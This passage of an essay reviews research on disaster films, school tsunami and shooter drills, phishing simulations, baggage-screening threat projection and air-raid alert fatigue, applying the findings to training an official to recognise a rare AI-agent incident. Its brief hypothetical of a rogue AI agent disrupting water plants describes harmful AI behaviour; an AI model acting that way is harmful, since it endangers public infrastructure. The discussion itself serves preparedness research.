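Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a 5-point scale. The increase was reliable but small, partly because viewers were already near the top of the scale. About 61% gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less so. Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and biodiversity loss, which are unrelated to ocean currents. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food did not change significantly. The film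 seems to have made people quicker to worry about the environment in general, rather than teaching them which environmental risks deserve concern.

After the film, viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes, with the average rating falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an 8-point scale. Lowe and colleagues summarise this as a reduced belief in the likelihood of extreme events, which is slightly broader than their data support. They asked about the sudden freeze only after the film, when people rated its likelihood at 4.34 out of 8, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

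Few viewers reported feeling fatalistic after the film. Just over 4% said there was no point in doing anything, while 44% said they would try to do more than they already did. Another 15% wanted to act but did not know enough about how to do so. Fewer than 3% planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government, even though the film blames politicians for ignoring the scientists. Lowe and colleagues report that some viewers were more motivated to act than before the film, but they give no earlier figures for these answers, so the size of the change is unclear.

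Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample of US adults for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). People who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who had not, and about half of them said the film had increased their worry. They also gave higher estimates of how likely several effects of warming were, such as the flooding of major cities and a shutdown of the Gulf Stream. Viewers were more concerned than non-viewers in both countries, but their estimates of likelihood seemed to be higher in the United States and lower in the other country.

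### Easy to imagine, easy to dismiss

Psychologists have a good explanation for the American pattern. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes that easier. John Carroll tested this in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978). Before the 1976 presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, although nobody had learned anything new about the candidates.

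Imagining a threat can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others were given obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the easily pictured disease thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine the harder one thought they were less likely to. The latter group apparently took their difficulty picturing the disease as a sign that they would not catch it.

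A big-budget film should help people imagine a disaster. One Norwich viewer said that the visual effects made the consequences more real than "a page of statistics", as one would expect from Carroll's result. That result would also explain why American viewers rated a Gulf Stream shutdown as more likely than non-viewers did. But Leiserowitz compared viewers with non-viewers, and people who already took global warming seriously may have been more likely to see the film. The Norwich study compared the same people before and after the film, and their likelihood ratings fell.

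The obvious explanation for the Norwich findings is that viewers knew they were watching fiction. Lowe and colleagues brought 11 of them together in small groups a month later, and most flatly disbelieved what they had seen. One asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day. Another complained that viewers couldn't tell where the truth ended and Hollywood started, and thought the film would have had more impact if they could. Several suggested they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

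Discounting can explain why the film failed to persuade, but not quite why belief fell, because viewers who dismissed it as entertainment should have left with the opinion they came with. For the film to lower their belief, it must have changed what they were rating. Perhaps the words "climate change" made viewers think of hotter summers before the film and of New York under ice afterwards, which they reasonably did not expect to see. Lowe and colleagues suggest something similar, that viewers came to regard extreme impacts as science fiction.

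Another possible explanation is Sherman and Cialdini's reversal, in which people judge an event less likely when they find it hard to imagine. The film contains few familiar British sights, and one member of the groups said it made the danger seem "a million miles away". Norwich viewers who tried to imagine the disaster at home had little from the film to draw on, and may have taken the difficulty as a sign that it would not happen there. American viewers saw familiar sights such as the Statue of Liberty. The reversal could explain both results, but nobody asked the Norwich viewers how easily they could imagine the disaster, so this is a guess.

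Neither mechanism explains much of what happened with *The Day After*. The most striking changes were in people's confidence and hopes of survival, not in their belief in nuclear weapons. Everyone knew that the missiles existed and worked. Only the characters were fictional, so viewers could dismiss much less of the film as fiction.

Rogue AI agents are closer to the sudden ice age, since most people know them mainly from films. An official who has seen several such films might find the report from the water plants easier to picture and take it more seriously, or might dismiss it because it sounds like a film plot. Climate role-playing games, in which players face the consequences of their own decisions, may be harder to dismiss than a story someone else wrote.

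### A month later

None of these studies followed a large group for long enough to show how an effect fades. Carroll asked for judgements straight after participants imagined an event, as did Sherman and colleagues. Schofield and Pavelchak went back to the households in their study after the broadcast but did not track them in later years. Scrivner and colleagues contacted their participants again after a month and found that those who had been distressed in April mostly still were, with a correlation of 0.77. That shows the questionnaire was reliable, but not how long any benefit of a horror film lasts.

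The best clue therefore comes from the 11 people in Norwich, who had volunteered to return and were probably more interested than most. Their sense of urgency had largely gone within four weeks. One had been recycling more, but expected the concern to fade until something else brought the subject up again. Another had wanted to do something but did not quite know what. A third complained that the film had just ended, whereas the BBC would have finished by telling people what they could do.

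The most persistent mental rehearsal anyone described came from a zombie film. After seeing *28 Days Later*, one man spent about a month wondering how he would survive and protect his family if the rest of the country turned into zombies. He said the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* had affected him only in the way every film does.

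## School and community drills for tsunamis, earthquakes and shootings

Some people who watched a climate disaster film in Norwich wanted to act afterwards but did not know how. In a drill, by contrast, participants practise an action but may hear very little about the danger. Drills have also been tested much more severely than dreams or films. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the coast of north-eastern Japan, where schools and neighbourhoods had practised for one and some people had held a drill just eight days before.

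The best-known success and one of the worst failures both happened in Unosumai, a district of Kamaishi. About 600 pupils from two schools there escaped to high ground. Nearby, well over 100 people drowned in and around a building where residents had held tsunami drills.

### The pupils of Kamaishi

Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University, began working with Kamaishi's teachers on disaster education in 2004. But fewer than 10% of the city's schoolchildren evacuated during an earthquake in 2006, according to the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*. SEEDS Asia, a disaster-education charity, says Katada responded with a project in which pupils made their own evacuation plans for the journey to and from school.

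Kamaishi East Junior High School and the neighbouring Unosumai Elementary School also drilled together, practising the route to Gozaisho-no-Sato, a care home about a kilometre away. Katada also taught the pupils three principles, which the legal scholar Toriyabe (鳥谷部, 2018) lists in *東日本大震災における釜石の奇跡と悲劇* as not trusting assumptions, doing one's best and being the first to evacuate. The assumptions they were not supposed to trust included hazard maps.

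The earthquake cut the power, so the deputy head of the junior high school could not use the loudspeakers. By the time he looked outside, members of the football club were already running and shouting that a tsunami was coming. The other pupils followed. The elementary school had sent its children up to the third floor, where the tsunami later left a car lodged, but its staff saw the older pupils leaving and took the children out after them.

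Both schools reached the care home, which lay outside the predicted flood zone, and counted everyone. The deputy head thought they were safe. But the slope behind the home had partly collapsed, and the pupils worried that an aftershock would bring down more of it, so they set off for a second care home further uphill. On the way they saw the tsunami behind them, and they ran on past the second home to a stone merchant's yard. The water flooded the first home and stopped at the foundations of the second.

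Katada credits the escape to preparation, and the football players' quick start supports that. The decision to leave the first care home is weaker evidence, because the pupils were afraid of a landslide and nobody seems to have worked out that the tsunami would be bigger than the map predicted. Their training may still have mattered, since pupils who had learned that Gozaisho-no-Sato was *the* safe place might have stayed despite the slope. But they were also lucky that the slope gave them a reason to leave.

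Kamaishi Elementary School, near the port, provides better evidence that the pupils themselves had learned something. Lessons had finished early, and most children had already left when the earthquake came. All of them survived, mostly without a teacher to lead them, in the very situation Katada had asked pupils to plan for.

In Wedge (2011), a Japanese magazine, Katada counts 1,927 elementary and 999 junior high pupils in Kamaishi who survived and five who died, a survival rate of 99.8%. Other counts of the survivors differ slightly. The city lost more than 1,000 of its roughly 40,000 people, or about 2.5%. At that rate, about 73 pupils would have died.

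This comparison makes the programme look better than it was. Schoolchildren can run, unlike many of the elderly people who died, and most were with teachers that afternoon. Many were never in the water's path, since The Japan Times' *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (2011) reports that the tsunami overwhelmed three of the city's 14 schools. Even in flooded areas, 96% of people survived, according to Leonard, Matsuo and Murakami's *Tsunami Evacuation*.

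The five pupils who died were absent from school or had already gone home. One girl went to help an elderly neighbour evacuate and died when a chest of drawers fell on her in an aftershock. Katada had told junior high pupils to run but also to protect others, and he believes she was following that advice. For this reason he refuses to call the programme a success, and he told the Government of Japan (2013) that the five deaths had made him reluctant to speak of a "miracle".

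### The disaster prevention centre

The two-storey Unosumai disaster prevention centre opened in February 2010, about 1.2 kilometres from the shore and only 4.3 metres above sea level. According to the official inquiry in Kamaishi City's *釜石市鵜住居地区防災センターにおける東日本大震災津波被災調査報告書* (2014), the city wanted to replace some ageing offices and add a fire station, and gave the building its name because it could borrow more easily for a disaster facility. The building was meant to house people after a disaster, and was not one of the district's four tsunami refuges, which included the grounds of a shrine and a hill behind a temple.

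Few residents had been coming to tsunami drills, and those who did complained about standing outside in the cold. Neighbourhood leaders asked the city if they could use the new centre instead, and the city agreed. Drills there drew 68 people in May 2010, 130 in August and 101 on March 3, 2011, when more people went to the centre than to the shrine or the temple.

On March 11, block leaders followed the drill and told their neighbours to go to the centre. Many walked there without hurrying, and some sat on benches outside until they heard someone shout that the tsunami had come. The water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor. The inquiry's preferred estimate is that 241 people had taken refuge there, of whom 34 survived. The city's earlier count included only people known from specific information to have been there, and came to 163, with the same 34 survivors. These two counts put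 the death toll between 129 and 207.

Several survivors told investigators that they thought the centre was the official refuge because they had used it in drills. One woman knew that the real refuge was the shrine, about 550 metres away, but went to the centre because of the drills and because she felt safer with everyone else. Following the crowd had saved the elementary school pupils that same afternoon. Some neighbourhood officers said they had always meant to use the temple in a real tsunami and saw the drills at the centre only as practice, but many of their neighbours did not know this.

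The drills were not the only cause. In February 2010, before anyone had held a drill at the centre, 34 people went there during a tsunami warning after an earthquake in Chile. They apparently went because of its name or because it was a new public building. The first official forecast in 2011 was also for a three-metre wave, well below the 6.4-metre sea wall. But the inquiry concluded that repeated drills had spread the belief that the centre was a refuge, and the survivors' explanations support this.

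The city had a chance to correct the mistake. After the Chilean warning, the official who ran the services in the building emailed colleagues that people would have to flee the building in a really big tsunami, and asked whether it should be taking anyone in. Nobody followed up. In 2017 a court rejected a claim by two bereaved families, finding that the city had publicised the correct refuges and had not misled residents. One family appealed and settled the following year. The court was deciding only what the city owed its residents, not what the drills had taught them.

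### The playground at Okawa

Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki stood beside a river, with a hill behind it. According to an inquiry report published by the city, the children got under their desks during the earthquake, then left their bags behind and lined up in the playground, as they had in drills. Within about six minutes of the earthquake, a loudspeaker there announced a major tsunami warning.

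They had rehearsed nothing beyond this point, and they stayed in the playground for most of the next 50 minutes. The head teacher was away. One teacher asked whether to go up the hill, but colleagues thought it would be too difficult. A mother who had heard the forecast on the radio urged the staff to go up, and a teacher told her to calm down. A pupil who asked about climbing was told it was too dangerous. Investigators later found no sign of landslides on the hill, but the teachers could not have known that, with aftershocks arriving every few minutes. The group finally set off for a slightly higher road junction beside the river just before the water came over the bank.

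Families had collected 27 children by then. Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *大川小津波訴訟、遺族側の勝訴が変える学校安全* lists 10 staff and 74 of the 108 enrolled pupils as dead or missing. Two of the 74 had been absent or left early, so 72 of the roughly 76 children still with their teachers died.

A smaller earthquake two days earlier had given the pupils extra practice. They evacuated to the same playground, and nothing happened. Some said this made them quicker to get under their desks on March 11, but at least one also recalled feeling less worried in the playground because of it. The experience seems to have improved the practised response but encouraged complacency about what came next.

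| Rehearsed by | Practised destination | Reached by the tsunami? | Next move | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Unosumai schools | Care home uphill | Yes | Went higher before the water came | 0 of about 600 |
| Unosumai residents | Disaster prevention centre | Yes | Stayed | 129 to 207 |
| Okawa pupils | School playground | Yes | Left as the water arrived | 72 of about 76 |

All three groups carried out their drill successfully, but each reached a place that the tsunami then flooded. The survivors were those who moved on in time.

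Okawa's drills were probably only part of the explanation, because the adults around the school were slow to leave too. Ishinomaki's inquiry identified 232 other people in the neighbourhood that afternoon, of whom 181 died. Of the 30 survivors there whose movements it could trace, only three had begun to escape before they saw the wave or heard about it from someone who had. Unosumai had lost 174 people to a tsunami in 1896, which may have helped its pupils take the danger seriously. But local history can also mislead. The Cabinet Office's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する集落ヒアリング調査* (2012), based on interviews in coastal communities, reports that some victims had stayed put because the 1960 tsunami had not reached them. The fairest comparison is therefore within Unosumai, between the pupils and the people in the centre, although the pupils were younger and better supervised.

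In 2019, Japan's Supreme Court upheld compensation for the families of 23 Okawa pupils. The ruling held the local governments responsible for the school's failure to take precautions that could have saved lives (Japan Disasters Digital Archive, *Compensation finalized for families of pupils killed in tsunami*).

### Comparing drilled and undrilled people

Famous cases like these attract attention because of how they ended, so a survey in Shichigahama, a coastal town further south, gives a better idea of what drills usually do. In *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior*, Nakamura, Yi and colleagues (2018) analysed answers from 2,314 adults who had been in the town during the earthquake, 67% of whom evacuated. People who had taken part in a tsunami drill had 1.99 times the odds of evacuating as those who had not, after adjustment for other differences between the two groups.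 For example, if 60 of every 100 undrilled people had left, about 75 of every 100 drilled people would have.

Tohoku University's *東日本大震災被災地域における学際研究により津波避難訓練の有効性を実証* (2018), the press release for the study, gives an odds ratio of 3.46 among people inside the flooded zone, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 8.4. Earthquake drills, lectures about disasters and hearing others talk about tsunamis made no significant difference.

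Attending lectures or earthquake drills did not predict evacuation, even though careful people presumably go to those as well as to tsunami drills. This makes it more likely that practising the evacuation itself helped, and not just that careful people were more likely to attend tsunami drills. The finding also fits Okawa, where the pupils had mastered the earthquake part of their drill.

A more serious limitation is that only survivors could answer the survey. A similar survey in Unosumai would have missed most of the people whose drills had led them to the disaster prevention centre. Respondents also answered 20 months after the event, and those who "evacuated" had not necessarily left promptly or gone to the right place.

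Mahdavian, Platt and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Affecting Survival in Tsunami Evacuation*, report that drills had no effect, but their evidence is much weaker. They asked students, mostly foreigners living in Japan, what they would do in an earthquake. About 22% of those with drill experience said they would help other people, compared with 17% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What people imagine doing is also a poor guide to what they will do. Of 13 survivors the researchers interviewed, only one, a 13-year-old boy, had run straight to safety.

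Earthquake drills are harder to evaluate. The largest is the Great ShakeOut, which began in California in 2008 and now takes place in many countries. At an announced time, participants drop to the floor, take cover under a table and hold on. Evaluations have mainly measured what participants know or intend. Johnson, Johnston and colleagues (2014), for example, studied what children in two Washington State school districts had learned from a ShakeOut, not how they behaved in an earthquake.

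Behaviour in real earthquakes is less encouraging. In *Immediate Behavioral Responses to Earthquakes in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Hitachi, Japan* (2016), Lindell, Prater and colleagues surveyed 589 people who had experienced the damaging 2011 earthquakes. The most common reaction in both cities was to freeze. People in Hitachi were less likely than people in Christchurch to drop and take cover, although Japanese children practise for earthquakes throughout their schooling. The earthquakes and buildings differed, so this does not show that drills fail. But it is a reason to doubt that people who can drop, cover and hold on when told to in a drill will also do it in an unexpected earthquake.

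### The costs of active-shooter drills

Tsunami drills can be run without simulating casualties, but some American school drills for armed attacks have included gunfire, fake blood and actors playing the attacker. At a training session in Monticello, Indiana, in 2019, officers had teachers kneel and shot them with plastic pellets, according to the state teachers' union. Other schools only practise a lockdown, in which the teacher locks the door, turns off the lights and keeps the class quiet and out of sight. Because both kinds are called active-shooter drills, it is difficult to say what effects such drills have.

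*Impacts of school shooter drills on the psychological well-being of American K-12 school communities* (ElSherief et al., 2021) examined 54 million social media posts connected with 114 schools in 33 states, using software to detect language associated with distress. Signs of anxiety, stress and depression were 39% to 42% higher in the 90 days after a drill than in the 90 days before it. Posts about civic action also increased, by 10% to 106% depending on the measure. American viewers of *The Day After* had shown a similar mix of gloom and readiness to act.

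The increase was large and lasted for weeks, but the research measured the language used in posts, not diagnosed illness. The posts came from pupils, parents and teachers who chose to write publicly, and the software could not identify which of them had been present at a drill. Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws and opposes many such drills, collaborated on the research. Most importantly for anyone planning a drill, the main figures do not separate quiet lockdowns from simulated attacks.

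In a small experiment, Zhe and Nickerson (2007) randomly assigned 74 children aged roughly 9 to 12 to either an unrelated activity or a calm intruder drill that adults explained first. Afterwards, the children who did the drill knew more about what to do and were no more anxious than the others. Schildkraut, Nickerson and Ristoff (2020) studied older pupils who took part in lockdown drills in a New York school district, and found that they felt better prepared but less safe.

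*School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a review by the US National Academies, recommends announcing drills in advance and avoiding both realistic simulations and deception, in which participants may believe that an attack is really happening. The evidence for practising lockdowns is modest, since it mostly concerns knowledge and confidence, not behaviour in real attacks. The case for adding simulated gunfire is weaker. Defenders argue that people need to experience stress to be able to act under it. That is plausible for police officers, who have to make decisions while someone is shooting, but it is hard to see how fake blood would help young children, who have to sit quietly behind a locked door.

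Katada had reached a similar view about tsunamis. In *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, Katada and Kanai (2016) criticise most disaster education in Japan before 2011 for either threatening children or giving them facts, and argue for teaching children to act on their own initiative. They were assessing their own programme, so they are not neutral, but their argument is consistent with the results from Shichigahama, where tsunami drills predicted evacuation and lectures did not. It also fits Witte's point that people need an effective action to take more than they need to be frightened further.

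### What made a drill transfer

The drills that worked in 2011 rehearsed the action people needed on the day. The organisers in Unosumai instead changed the destination to make their drill more comfortable, then judged it by attendance. An earthquake drill that ended in a playground also left out the decision that mattered most at Okawa. Rehearsing that decision would have meant asking the staff beforehand who could order everyone up the hill if the head was away.

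Permission to act also seems to matter. The football players in Kamaishi did not wait for an announcement, which they would not have heard because the loudspeakers were not working. Okawa's staff had a clear official warning but spent the time discussing it. Both Kamaishi programmes had already failed in a minor real event, one in 2006 and the other in 2010. Katada redesigned his after the failure, while the city ignored an email.

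The Kamaishi pupils followed a rule to run after any strong earthquake, so they needed almost no other evidence before acting. The rule did not make them any better at telling large tsunamis from small ones. It is sensible when the shaking is the signal and a false alarm means an hour on a hillside. The official with the report about the water plants has no such signal, but could still practise a first step that causes little disruption, such as switching the pumps to manual control.

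## Simulated phishing and planted threats in baggage screening

A phishing email is harder to notice than an earthquake. Criminals make it look like ordinary work email so that the recipient will type in a password or open a harmful file, and the recipient has to spot it among the day's other messages. Many organisations now send their own staff fake phishing emails and teach those who click. The next fake email tests what they learned, so researchers can measure the results of this training repeatedly, on thousands of people.

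### One company's campaign

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed a simulated phishing campaign for 15 months at a company with more than 56,000 employees, of whom 14,733 took part. Fake emails arrived at random times among each employee's real ones. For example, one asked the employee to move their account to a new system, and another had a parcel delivery note attached. If the employee clicked on a link, a fake website asked for their password. The company recorded clicks separately from any dangerous actions that followed, such as entering a password.

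Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a training page immediately after taking a dangerous action. The page explained that the email was a company exercise, pointed out the clues in it, and offered a video and quizzes, but employees could close it immediately. The other half never saw the page. Each participant received eight fake emails. The company cancelled a ninth, which imitated a fraud where criminals pose as the chief executive, because it caused confusion.

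The half with training clicked more often, 3,593 times compared with 3,087 for the others, or about 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails they received. They also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155. Lain and colleagues had expected the page to help, and a specialist firm had designed it according to the usual guidelines.

A warning on the email itself worked much better. The third of participants who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while the third who saw a short warning above each fake email clicked 1,427 times. But the company did not put these warnings on suspicious-looking real emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

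### A small average benefit

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, got a slightly better result at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. They analysed eight monthly rounds of fake emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees, who were randomly assigned to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only a web error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each format had a general version and one tailored to the email that had fooled them.

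Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average. This difference was statistically reliable but much smaller than the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a vacation policy change. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

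The benefit was small partly because few people received much training. In a typical round, only the employees who clicked, about 10%, saw any. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, avoided this problem by analysing employees who had completed their training before the test. At an American financial technology company, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 also did interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until afterwards. Each then received one fake email within three months. About 10.5% of the trained employees clicked on it, compared with 9.8% of the untrained, and the difference was not statistically significant.

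The title overstates the evidence. With only 462 untrained employees, the margin of error on the difference is almost three percentage points either way, so Rozema and Davis could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies of all kinds of cybersecurity training. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by about one standard deviation. The average improvement in behaviour was about a third as large, and the plausible range included no improvement. Training would therefore look much more useful in an evaluation that only quizzed people than in one that counted how often they clicked on phishing links.

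### Why the results differ

The time between tests may explain part of the disagreement. Lain, Jost and colleagues tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company with three fake emails over about six weeks (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024). Among employees who fell for at least one, 10 of the 127 who received no training submitted details to all three fake websites, compared with 1 of the 151 who saw a training page.

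Another group in that trial got an email the morning after a mistake instead of a lesson. The email was copied to their manager and warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. This group clicked less often than those who saw the training page, and submitted their details about as rarely. Lain and colleagues concluded that the training page helped by reminding people about phishing, not by teaching them anything. Their interviews with 25 volunteers support this. Almost everyone who remembered the page had closed it without reading it, and the few who read it said they already knew the rules.

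The effect of a reminder should fade with time, which would explain why training helped when the next test came within weeks but not in the 15-month campaign, where the emails were about two months apart. This is only a plausible guess, since the two campaigns also differed in other ways.

Changes in how hard the emails are to spot can also be mistaken for learning. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest gain. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the whole workforce was in the programme, so later months could be compared only with the first month, not with an untrained group. The success rates of individual emails ranged from 0% to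 36%, so a few emails that were easier to spot later in the year could have produced much of the decline. In Rozema and Davis's trial, greater difficulty alone raised the click rate from 7% to 15%.

| Trial | Employees | Time between training and next test | Untrained comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 | About two months | Random half | More clicks with training |
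| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | About a month | Random fifth | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 | Two weeks or more | 510 people | Fewer repeat mistakes |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Up to three months | 462 people | No clear effect |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 | About a month | None | Successful attacks halved |

Compulsory training might also work better because people finish it. In San Diego, employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one but did not finish it. Those who finished may have been more conscientious, though employees who completed a page of advice showed no such advantage. But completion cannot be the whole explanation, because everyone Rozema and Davis counted as trained had finished the training, and in the six-week trial, compulsory training did not help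 employees who had already failed twice.

Not clicking is also a poor measure of detection, because someone who recognises a fraud and someone who never opens the email get the same score. Reporting the email is better evidence that a person noticed something, and it can protect colleagues. In the 15-month campaign, about 10% of the reports of fake emails came within five minutes of delivery. During its last five months, employees' reports exposed 252 large, real phishing campaigns. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 17 cases had both a report and a click, and the first report came before the first click in 9 of them.

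The evidence that training increases reporting is weak. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect. A 2026 poster abstract from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, describes 37% more reporting after interactive training, but it has the same three-group design as their study and may be an earlier analysis of the same data.

### A false sense of security

Training increased clicking in the 15-month campaign, and Lain and colleagues suggested that the training page had given employees a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete replies. Among those who remembered seeing the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But the replies were anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked more.

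The later interviews make the explanation more believable. Some employees mistook the training page for a security system that had just blocked a real attack. One employee who fell for two of the three tests was confident of never having received a real phishing email at work. Another said they were completely sure that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. That person detected the threat but had apparently learned that responding carelessly had no consequences.

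In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. About 20% of those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people click on almost everything. After adjusting for differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page made another click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely, an effect they call emboldening.

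The effect was larger when the next email used similar tricks, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. A good lesson should do the opposite, because similar emails should be the easiest to recognise. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking, or fully separate it from differences between people who click and people who don't.

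The San Diego trial randomly assigned people who clicked to see either training or an error message, and the training groups did slightly better. Simulated phishing therefore probably doesn't generally create a false sense of security, though a badly designed page may. Hydari and colleagues found almost no increase in clicking after pages that explained both why people fall for the trick and how to report it.

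### Suspicion of harmless emails

Even a large drop in clicks on simulated phishing emails might only mean that employees had grown suspicious of all emails, including genuine invoices. Checking for this requires testing how they respond to legitimate emails as well as simulated phishing.

Laboratory tests can include both phishing and genuine emails. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a ten-minute test in which people rate 40 safe and fraudulent emails. The test uses d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds apart. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants correctly judged about three in four emails of each kind, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.35. They asked for more information about only 8% of the phishing emails, barely more than the 7% for genuine ones. People who receive a disaster warning, by contrast,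 nearly always seek confirmation.

Training can leave people too suspicious. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, participants given either of two kinds of training wrongly flagged legitimate emails. One rejected a genuine message from a mayor's office because it seemed to be using the mayor's authority as a trick.

False alarms matter less when checking them takes little effort. About half of the 7,191 real emails that employees reported during the 15-month campaign were harmless. Software sorted most of the reported emails, leaving the security staff to examine about one and a half emails a day. The company could therefore encourage people to report anything doubtful.

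### Missing what is rare

Laboratory tests of phishing usually contain many more fraudulent emails than a well-filtered inbox does. People are more likely to miss things simply because they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

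Wolfe and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated baggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). As targets became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Their threshold for reporting a target had risen, while their sensitivity had stayed about the same. If sensitivity is constant, an increase in misses from 7% to 30% means the threshold rose by almost one standard deviation, nearly twice as much as the complacent official's did in the earlier example.

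When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that many of these misses happened because people pressed "no" out of habit and noticed too late. But when Wolfe's group offered the same chance with more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets.

The 2007 experiments also tested a remedy, in which volunteers periodically did a short burst of searches with common targets and feedback after each answer. They then missed fewer targets when they went back to searching for rare ones without feedback. The improvement came almost entirely from a lower threshold for reporting a target, with little or no gain in sensitivity, so false alarms also increased.

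### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports use a similar method called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to one of the images. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message explains that the weapon was fake, and the screener checks the real bag again. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss.

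Planted threats are better practice than most simulated phishing because screeners get feedback after both hits and misses, and see the threats among hundreds of ordinary bags. They also make weapons seem less rare, which should keep screeners from gradually needing more evidence before they flag a bag. However, airports can mostly measure only how well screeners find the planted weapons, because real bombs are far too rare to show whether the practice helps screeners find them.

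Sensitivity can improve too, but that takes practice in recognising what threats look like. Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008) found that airport screeners who trained regularly on a large library of X-ray images became better at telling bags with threats from harmless ones. The improvement extended to some threats that were not in the library. Planting many easy, familiar weapons in a short period might keep screeners alert without teaching them to recognise an unfamiliar bomb.

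### Practising for a rare AI warning

Most catastrophe scenarios, like RAND's exercise, include no harmless cases for comparison and give participants no feedback on whether they judged a warning correctly. They may still serve as a reminder, but the phishing trials suggest this effect could fade within weeks.

The official who received the report about the water plants could instead spend half an hour a month practising on 20 short incident reports. Most would describe faulty sensors, botched updates or ordinary criminals, and one or two would involve incidents caused by an AI agent. The official would dismiss each report, ask for more information or raise the alarm, and then learn the answer straight away. The organisers would count false alarms as well as misses, and tell the official that real cases are much rarer than in the exercise.

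This would probably make the official more ready to act, and might improve their judgement if the reports contained realistic clues. But the organisers would have to invent many of the AI cases, so the official would learn to recognise whatever the organisers imagined.

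## Repeated alarms and false alarms

Baggage screeners miss weapons partly because they rarely see one. People who hear alarms every day may stop responding for the opposite reason. They may stop believing the alarms because earlier ones were false, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but they might also tire of alarms that are accurate. Better forecasts could restore trust in the alarms but would do little for people who are worn out by them.

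### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, developers working with the Ukrainian government released a phone app that sounds a loud alert when an air raid threatens the user's region. Sirens and social media carried the same alerts. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak studied 3,256 of these alerts between March and September 2022, using anonymous location data from about 17 million phones.

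For each alert, the researchers measured how far phones in the region moved each minute, from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and jumped immediately afterwards, which suggests that people were reacting to the alert and not to something they had already noticed. From July to September, however, the jump was much smaller than in the spring.

Van Dijcke and colleagues also looked at altitude, because people might have taken shelter without travelling far. In the first two months, phones moved downwards after an alert, as they would if their owners were going into basements. By the summer this movement had almost disappeared. Many Ukrainians also followed the "rule of two walls", which means staying indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the street. Sheltering this way in their own hallways does not fully explain the decline, because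 the response fell just as much among phones that were away from home throughout the alert.

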